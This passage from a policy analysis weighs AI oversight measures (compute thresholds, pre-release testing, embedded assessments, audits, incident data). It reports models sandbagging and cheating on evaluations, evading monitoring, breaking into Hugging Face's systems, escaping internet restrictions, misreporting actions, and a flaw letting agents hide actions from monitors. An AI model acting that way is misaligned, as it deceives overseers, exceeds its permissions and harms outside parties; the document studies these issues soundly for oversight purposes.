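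The estimate leaves out some drawbacks of reporting. The government needs staff to read the reports and ask sensible questions. BIS described the information as extremely sensitive, and a central collection of developers' training plans and security measures would be an attractive target for spies. Legislators might also think a register had dealt with the problem, and so delay a testing law that would contribute more. None of these drawbacks seems serious enough to justify rejecting a simple register, but the risk of a leak is a good reason to collect only what officials will use.

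### Alternatives to compute thresholds

A government that wants reports or further checks could choose a different trigger. A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. A company threshold applies to every developer above a certain revenue or research budget. A government could also require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify their largest customers and report unusual use.

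| Trigger | Coverage | Cost | Verifiability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models, including many harmless ones | Low | Fairly good, from records of chips and computing time | Before or during training |
| Capability | Closest to the danger, if the tests are good | High, because someone must test each model | Poor where tests are unreliable | Once there is a model to test |
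| Company size | Everything a large developer does, but nothing from small ones | Low to moderate | Good, from company accounts | At any time |
| Duties on cloud providers | Anyone who rents enough computing power, but not owners of their own data centres | Potentially high, especially if providers monitor use | A useful check on developers' reports | During training or use |

The best evidence on how experts compare these triggers is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the OECD and other institutions. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

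| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| The limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |

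The experts clearly preferred capability thresholds in principle. But they wanted verifiability most, and they thought the tests needed for capability thresholds had serious limits. These views are compatible if compute is used to select models for scrutiny and capability determines what happens to them. Their views on timing also favour capability tests. They scored checking thresholds before deployment at 1.46, during training at 0.83, and before training, when compute thresholds have their main advantage, at 0.46.

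Opinion about compute was unusually divided. Respondents from private companies rated its use as a trigger for scrutiny at −0.17 on average, while everyone else rated it at 0.79. Part of the gap may be because companies would have to do the paperwork, but their staff may also know more about how poorly compute tracks danger. Like other agreement surveys, this one doesn't measure effects. It was also conducted when reasoning models, which gain a lot from extra inference, were only just appearing, so a new survey might find less support for compute.

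Company thresholds avoid the need to measure each model. A developer with high revenue would have to report on its internal models, however much compute it used to train them, and on the tools it builds around them. Goemans and colleagues see rules for companies as a useful foundation, but they warn that such rules work poorly for openly released models that many people modify, that licences can protect established companies from competition, and that compliance can turn into box-ticking.

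Cloud providers could supply independent evidence of compute use. Ansari reviews proposals for them to check customers' identities and keep records, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This is fairly practical for training, which involves a few identifiable customers running long, large jobs. It is harder for inference, which involves an enormous number of small requests, and monitoring their content would intrude on users' privacy. Goemans and colleagues add that dangerous use may not require enough computation to stand out.

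For training runs, a second source would make false reports riskier. In the chain at the start, suppose records from cloud providers raise the chance of a truthful report from 90% to 95%. The share of dangerous models stopped rises only from 10.8% to 11.4%, because the later steps are still weak. A government in that position would gain more by giving its officials the power to act than by checking reports against a second source.

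Compute and capability thresholds can also work in sequence. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing them all costs $200 million. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, testing those costs $40 million. Testing the other 160 would cost $160 million and find two more dangerous models, at $80 million each, so the filter makes sense if missing one does less than $80 million of expected harm. This assumes the tests detect every dangerous model. If they detect only half, each further discovery costs $160 million.

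## How much does testing before deployment contribute?

An analyst can estimate how much pre-release testing contributes by multiplying three quantities:

contribution = chance that the test detects the danger × chance that the finding changes the decision × effect of the change

Suppose testers detect 70% of dangerous models, developers change their plans after 80% of those findings, and each change removes 75% of the risk from the model. Testing then removes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% of the risk from dangerous releases. If a law requires such testing from developers who account for 80% of the risk, and compliance is 90%, the share of risk removed falls to about 30% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.42).

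The 80% should include only decisions that the test changed. If a quarter of those developers would have added the same safeguards anyway, the figure drops to 60% and the contribution to about 32%.

| Improvement | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Developers act on every finding | 53% |
| Every change removes all the risk from the model | 56% |
| Tests detect every dangerous model | 60% |

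Testing also costs money, delays every model and holds back some harmless ones. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, five of which are dangerous and would each do $400 million of damage. A test costs $1 million, the wait for its result costs $2 million, and holding back a harmless model after a false alarm costs $25 million.

| | Ordinary test | Weak test | Test with a stricter pass mark |
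|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models detected | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Harmless models held back | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Damage avoided | $840 million | $480 million | $1,080 million |
| Tests and waiting | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| False alarms | $200 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| Net benefit | +$340 million | −$20 million | +$180 million |

The weak test does slightly more harm than good, because it misses more dangers without shortening the wait. The stricter test prevents the most damage but has a smaller net benefit than the ordinary one, because it holds back three times as many harmless models.

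Developers may prefer laxer tests than this calculation favours. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that companies can lose customers to less cautious rivals if they delay a model for more testing, while many of the harms from AI fall on other people.

### Can tests detect the danger?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-deployment tests doesn't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They give three main reasons:

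- Many tests don't measure the ability they claim to measure. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions by taking shortcuts, for example.
- Good results may not carry over to real use. When researchers retrained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.
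- Testers can't foresee every way that people will use a model or every way it could fail.

A high test score may exaggerate a model's danger, as when AI matched expert virologists on a written test but gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Tests may also miss dangers. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. In experiments, some models have also performed worse when tested than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

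Suppose a test detects 70% of dangerous models that don't recognise it as a test, but only 20% of those that do. If 30% of dangerous models recognise it, overall detection falls to 55% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), and testing removes 33% of the risk instead of 42%. The test's designers may not notice the change, because a model that hides its abilities looks the same as one that lacks them.

Passing an unreliable test is weak evidence that a model is safe. If 10% of models are dangerous and a test detects 70% of them without flagging any safe ones, a model that passes still has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If the test detects only 20%, the chance is about 8%, slightly below the original 10%.

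Red teaming can find dangers that a standard test misses, because the testers adapt their attacks to the model. But a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they attempt.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how uncertain a result can be. METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete in half of its attempts. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In June, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved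 cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Estimates of long time horizons would have been unreliable even without cheating, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. If a law restricted every model with a time horizon above 50 hours, it would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under the second and third scoring rules but not the first.

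METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but the outside test added little to what OpenAI already knew on this question.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was obvious enough for METR and OpenAI to detect, but warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, behaves better or hides its faults better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also reports that Astra could underperform in tests without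 detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved, which is the more natural reading because the evasion occurred mainly under instruction, but better hiding would also reduce the number of flags.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help for a while, but if time horizons keep doubling every four months, as Newsroom America reports, models would outgrow tasks four times as long as their current time horizon in eight months. METR described AI abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). A law that names a particular test could therefore be out of date before it takes effect.

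### Do findings change decisions?

Three decisions by OpenAI show how hard it is to estimate the formula's second term. The last column is a judgement about the baseline, because nobody observed what OpenAI would have done without its tests.

| Model | Main finding | Decision | Likely result without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (2025) | Little more dangerous than existing open models | Release the weights | Unclear: OpenAI might have released it anyway or waited |
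| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Release with stronger safeguards and limits on cyber use | Release with weaker safeguards or wider access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and reporting its actions | Cancel the release | Release in October, or somewhat later |

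The evidence for GPT-6 Astra comes mostly from OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the top level in its safety policy. It confirmed that rating on 1 September based on further tests, including expert assessments of attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, released the model on 3 September, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

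The tests probably caused those limits, since OpenAI's policy links safeguards to the rating, but they are less likely to have caused the whole delay. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had also strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, so some of Astra's improvements would probably have come without the Critical rating.

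OpenAI's refusal rates for those safeguards also don't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent. When testers tried to trick each model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. But attackers can try again, and if they made ten independent attempts at these rates, at least one would succeed 59% of the time with Astra and more than 99% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of only about 41%. This calculation is a simplification, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as stricter treatment of high-risk accounts.

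OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work too, including work by people defending computer systems. If defenders lose more from the safeguards than attackers do, the effect term could be negative. OpenAI planned to expand defenders' access, presumably to reduce that risk.

The baseline is clearer for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The company confirmed that it had cancelled the launch after internal tests, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.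 OpenAI's explanation is more credible because the company gave up a planned product after its own tests than it would be if the company had made the claim without giving anything up.

But other events might have delayed the launch anyway. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models. OpenAI could hardly have launched a new model for complex independent tasks during that pause. Its chief executive had also just endorsed calls for slower AI development, so an October launch would have been awkward.

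The amount of harm avoided is unknown. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI is still refining the underlying model. If OpenAI repairs the fault before a later release, the test will have prevented most of the harm from that fault, but if it releases a model with much the same fault after six months, the test will only have delayed the harm. Cancelling a public release also doesn't by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that its bar is "extremely high" for models it ships to users.

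*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested gpt-oss before the decision to release its weights. Because anyone can retrain an open model, the researchers retrained it themselves to remove its refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

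Even after this retraining, gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level. On some biology tests, it did slightly better than existing open models. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way, so the comparison may overstate how much danger gpt-oss added. They write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

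How much that study contributed depends heavily on what OpenAI would have done without it. If OpenAI would have published the weights anyway, the study didn't change the risk, although worse results would have given OpenAI a reason not to publish. If OpenAI would have kept the weights private, the study helped lead to a release that added a small risk, which the benefits of an open model may still justify. Testing before release is especially valuable for open models, because a developer can't recall the weights if it discovers a danger later.

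In all three cases, OpenAI ran or commissioned the main tests, made the decisions and published the explanations. The cases show that a test can influence a release, but they can't support a figure like the 80% in the formula. To estimate that figure, an analyst would need to know how often a worrying finding led to no change, and companies have little reason to publish those cases.

Developers can also act on unclear results. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Suppose a test gives a clear warning for 40% of dangerous models and an unclear result for another 40%. If developers respond only to clear warnings, testing removes 24% of the risk (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.75). If they respond to both, it removes 48%, but they also hold back more harmless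 models.

### Risks before and after release

Suppose 30% of the risk arises inside the developer's company before release, and another 20% comes from later changes to the model, its tools or the way people use it. A test just before release affects only the other 50% of the risk, so its contribution falls from 42% to 21%.

Risk before release is becoming more important because developers now use their most capable models in their own research. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is persuasive for the unreleased model that played a key role in the breach, but a little too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, according to Fortune (2026). METR had tested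 GPT-5.6 Sol in June and reported an unusually high rate of cheating, which was at least a warning sign. Apollo Research also has an interest in the argument, since it has been preparing to provide the deeper assessments it recommends.

Later changes can make any one-off check out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion accurate at the time can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. For example, a company might have to repeat part of a cyber test whenever it gave a released model access to new tools.

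### When testing causes harm

Some evaluations in 2026 harmed people outside the company that ran them. OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's production systems during internal testing, and Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it occurred. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI in which agents escaped their restrictions and reached outside systems, although some happened outside formal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing its models' past actions during testing and might find more incidents.

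These harms count as costs of testing. In the example with 100 models, the ordinary test had a net benefit of $340 million a year. If 2% of tests cause an incident that does $50 million of damage, the net benefit falls to $240 million. If each incident does $200 million of damage, testing has a net cost of $60 million, even if every test detects dangers as well as before.

Testing may not be responsible for all the damage from an incident. A model that breaks out of a test might have done something similar in ordinary internal use, so only the additional harm counts against testing. Incidents can also reveal weaknesses that would have mattered more later, although a breach is a harmful way to discover that a test environment is insecure. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated its training systems better and expanded its monitoring, and any harm those changes prevent is a benefit.

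OpenAI claims, based on its own later tests, that the safeguards it used in its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, much of the harm came from testing without protections that already existed. In a test OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but even 100 runs without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

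Laws that require more tests of dangerous abilities will also create more opportunities for accidents. Testing a model without its safeguards can give a better estimate of its abilities, but it makes a containment failure more serious. A testing mandate should therefore also set a containment standard, and any assessment of the mandate should include the cost of meeting that standard.

### Other ways to examine a developer

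Testing a finished model is only one way to look for danger. The alternatives differ in what the examiner can see, who controls the findings and when the work happens.

| Method | Access | Independence | Timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Full | None | At any stage | Staff and computing time |
| Outside tests through an interface | The model and whatever else the developer shares | Moderate, and lower if the developer can block publication | Usually just before release | Fairly low |
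| Embedded assessments | Internal systems, staff and documents | Moderate to high, depending on the contract | During development, and possibly all the time | High, with some risk to trade secrets |
| Audits of the company | Records, systems and decisions across the company | High if the auditor doesn't depend on the company for work | At intervals and after major changes | High |
| Monitoring after release | Actual use, unless people run the model themselves | Low, since the developer usually does it | After release | A continuing cost in computing and staff |

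Developers can test early and often, and they know their systems best, but they also choose the tests and decide what to publish. Outsiders can reach different conclusions. OpenAI described Astra as its best-behaved model and much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authority. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both results could be correct, because the scenarios differed, but someone who read only OpenAI's results would have had a more favourable impression of Astra.

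Outside testers can usually only send a model tasks and read its answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and access to the model's raw written reasoning. In return, METR's report needed OpenAI's approval. METR said that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that were based on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

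Embedded assessors have access similar to employees' and often work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first case. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Testing a finished model could not have revealed them, because they were in the company's monitoring.

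A pilot at OpenAI that summer also found serious flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public summary was broad, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it.

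Deep access doesn't guarantee public accountability. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't fully check one of the study's most important conclusions. Access can also fall short of what companies promise. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

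Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter, with developers allowed to redact only sensitive information. They also want assessors to be able to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body. This last recommendation matters most for the second term in the formula, because an assessor who finds every fault but can report it only to the manager responsible may change very few decisions.

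Audits have a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor could examine who may override a safety finding, how well the company protects its models from theft, and what it does with models it never releases. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

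Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Experts in the 2024 survey favoured audits, but on the assumption that they would be done well, and a first-level audit may fall far short of that. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company they examine chooses and pays them. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which may eventually provide evidence of what audits achieve.

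Monitoring after release can detect unexpected uses and later changes, which a pre-release test can't. OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool-using work for its outside users, which it says uses significant computing power. But monitoring works only if somebody responds quickly enough. In the training incident of 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, so an attack that took one hour would have succeeded.

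The value of adding one of these methods depends on what a company already does. Suppose a developer's models cause an expected $200 million of harm a year through release and another $100 million through internal use. Tests through an interface remove 42% of the release risk, or $84 million. An embedded team would raise the detection rate before release from 70% to 80%, which is worth another $12 million, and would remove 30% of the internal risk, which is worth $30 million. The team would be worth paying for if it cost less than $42 million a year. Most of its value would come from reducing the internal risk, which the existing tests can't do.

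## What evidence would be enough to rank partial measures?

To show that one measure prevents more harm than another, an analyst needs evidence for every step between each measure and the objective. A safeguard on a chatbot, for example, prevents a catastrophe only if companies install it, it stops dangerous requests, and the people it stops are less able to do harm as a result. Each kind of evidence covers some of these steps, and the analyst has to use judgement for the rest.

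| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance records | Companies did what a rule requires | That doing so lowered any risk |
| Tests of a safeguard | How often it stops a chosen set of attacks | That real attackers would do no better, and that the blocked attacks would have led to harm |
| Randomised trials | How much AI, or a safeguard, changes people's success at a task | That success at the task leads to real attacks |
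| Natural experiments | How a law changed something measurable in real conditions | That the change also makes catastrophes less likely |
| Incident data | How much harm people recorded | How much harm would have occurred without the measure |

The table's rows are ordered from evidence closest to the measure to evidence closest to the final harm. Randomised trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, while incident data are closer to the outcomes people care about.

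### Compliance records and framework ratings

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) distinguishes governance activity, governance value and risk reduction. Suppose a bank logs every use of an AI assistant by its loan officers. Keeping the log is a governance activity. The log has value if a manager with enough authority learns from it that officers are accepting bad advice, and it reduces risk only if the manager then changes how officers use the assistant. A compliance record usually proves only that the log exists. The distinction is more useful than the study's results, which came from 120 answers by a language model playing bank employees.

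Ratings of companies' safety frameworks have a similar limit because they score documents. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each framework contained certain commitments, but not whether the commitments were any good. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything, or for making commitments it later breaks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results.

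The companies' ranking also depends on what the raters count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this could make a substantial difference to safety, but they assume, without testing it, that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. A company's score could triple while its risk fell a lot or hardly at all, so a rating can't substitute for the effect on risk when estimating a measure's contribution.

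### When are two safeguard tests comparable?

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got a model to fulfil. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. To compare two safeguards fairly, testers need to use the same attacks, amount of effort, underlying model and definition of success.

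The number of attempts testers make can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined reported that a new attack worked on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the testers had drawn 392 responses to each request for the new attack and picked the most promising, while they drew only one for the older attack. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, without any attack, 50 times each to a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, at a setting that makes its answers more random. They got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests.

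A difference in testing effort could easily reverse a ranking of safeguards. Suppose safeguard A lets 5% of requests through when testers try each one once, and safeguard B lets 40% through when they try each one 100 times. If the attempts are independent and the requests equally hard, B lets through only about 0.5% of single attempts, a tenth of A's rate, even though its measured rate is eight times as high.

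The requests used to test a safeguard may not be harmful. One set of 160 included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model fulfilled it. A safeguard that sensibly allows harmless requests would look weak on such a test.

Errors in deciding what counts as a success can also create a false difference. Testers usually let another program judge the answers, and

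measured success rate = (share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures mistaken for successes × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge labels 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures on the first model as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

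The underlying model affects a filter's test results because it may refuse some requests by itself. If filter A protects a model that already refuses half of all harmful requests, and filter B protects one that refuses none, their results reflect differences between the models as well as the filters.

Outsiders often can't check any of this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) notes that a claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" typically comes without the prompts or the instructions to the raters. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to publish such material or show it to confidential reviewers. If authors could do neither, their claim could not be used to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This would make published tests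 easier to compare, but it wouldn't apply to reports that companies publish themselves.

### The trial with laboratory novices

A safeguard that blocks every dangerous request still prevents little harm if the answers would not have helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. Most forecasters had overestimated the trial's results.

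The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading language models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally detect dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts at five tasks. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

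Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, so the difference could easily be chance. The group with language models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

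The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggests that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

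This ratio is a measure of uplift, and it limits what a safeguard on a model can achieve. If the safeguard works perfectly, attackers do as well as they would have done without AI, so

largest share of successes that a safeguard can prevent = 1 − (1 ÷ uplift)

| Uplift | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Most a safeguard can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 100 | 74 | None |
| 1.42 | 100 | 142 | 30% |
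| 2.62 | 100 | 262 | 62% |

At the bottom of the interval, AI makes success less likely, so blocking it would increase the number of successes. The largest share of successes a safeguard could prevent could be higher for a whole attack than for one task. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks compounds to 2.9, and a safeguard could then prevent up to 65% of successes, although the trial's pooled estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32. AI could also encourage more people to try, which the formula leaves out.

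A result from mid-2025 doesn't settle how much today's models help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on its tests, which combine biology and software, and that one 2025 model wrote and ran a protocol with which a laboratory robot assembled DNA. Robots could make up for some of the manual skill that novices lack. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate.

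These newer findings don't prove that uplift in the laboratory has grown, because models were already beating experts on written tests in mid-2025 and the novices still gained little. The findings are still a good reason to repeat the trial with current models and more people. If 6.6% succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

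A new trial could also add a third group that uses models with their safeguards switched on. If 20% of people succeeded with unprotected models, 12% with protected ones and 10% with only the internet, the safeguards would have removed 8 of the 10 percentage points that AI added. That would be direct evidence of the safeguards' effect on the task, but not on attacks. Hong and colleagues' volunteers, for example, didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

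### Can the staggered start of AI laws show what they achieve?

In a natural experiment, researchers compare people, companies or places that a law happens to treat differently. The usual calculation is

effect = change where the law applies − change where it doesn't

AI laws seem to offer an opportunity to gather evidence for ranking partial measures. The EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028.

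The main difficulty is that a developer may apply one policy everywhere. Suppose New York's law makes developers fix faults in their models, and serious incidents fall from 100 to 70 a year in both New York and Texas because people in both states use the same models. Subtracting the change in Texas from the change in New York gives an effect of zero (−30 minus −30), although the law prevented 30 incidents a year in each state. Scotland's minimum price for alcohol was easier to study because shops in England could keep charging less.

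Analysts could compare developers instead of places, but there are very few developers. If a law covers three of six developers, there are 20 ways to pick the three. Even if all three improved more than the others, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing that pattern if the law had no effect. If the law covered two of four developers, the chance would be 1 in 6. The laws also aim to cover all the largest developers, so the companies left for comparison are smaller or foreign, and their risks may change for other reasons.

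The dates when these laws take effect also don't clearly mark when companies change their behaviour. Companies prepare for a law before it starts, and by 2028 many of those covered by the Illinois law will already have hired auditors under voluntary agreements. California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Companies might change their behaviour only after the first fine.

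The staggered dates may still show how laws affect disclosure, such as whether developers publish more audit findings once Illinois requires audits, but they are unlikely to show how much harm a law prevents. A regulator could get better evidence from a randomized rollout. If it planned to require thorough audits of 200 models but had enough auditors for only 100 in the first year, it could choose the first 100 at random and compare how many serious faults users later found in each group.

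### What incident data can't show

A law that requires incident reports can make recorded incidents rise while real ones fall. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and companies report 10% of them, giving 100 reports. After the law passes, there are 600 incidents a year and companies report half, giving 300 reports. Without a reporting duty, companies can keep the details to themselves. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong.

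A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would still happen 39% of the time.

The problem is worst for loss of control, in which developers can no longer predict or steer an AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, warn that people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace their cause or recover from them. They reviewed 19 studies that examined properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in models available up to mid-2025, and found none that reliably showed how systems would behave in real use. Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be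 too risky to run.

A ranking by strength of evidence would therefore put measures against loss of control below measures against fraud, even if the measures against loss of control prevented far more harm. Uuk and colleagues recommend that regulators adjust the evidence they expect to the type of risk. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify accepting every claim about a risk that is hard to study. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by giving a weakly supported measure a wide range of possible effects instead of a low score.

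### Ranking measures with uncertain effects

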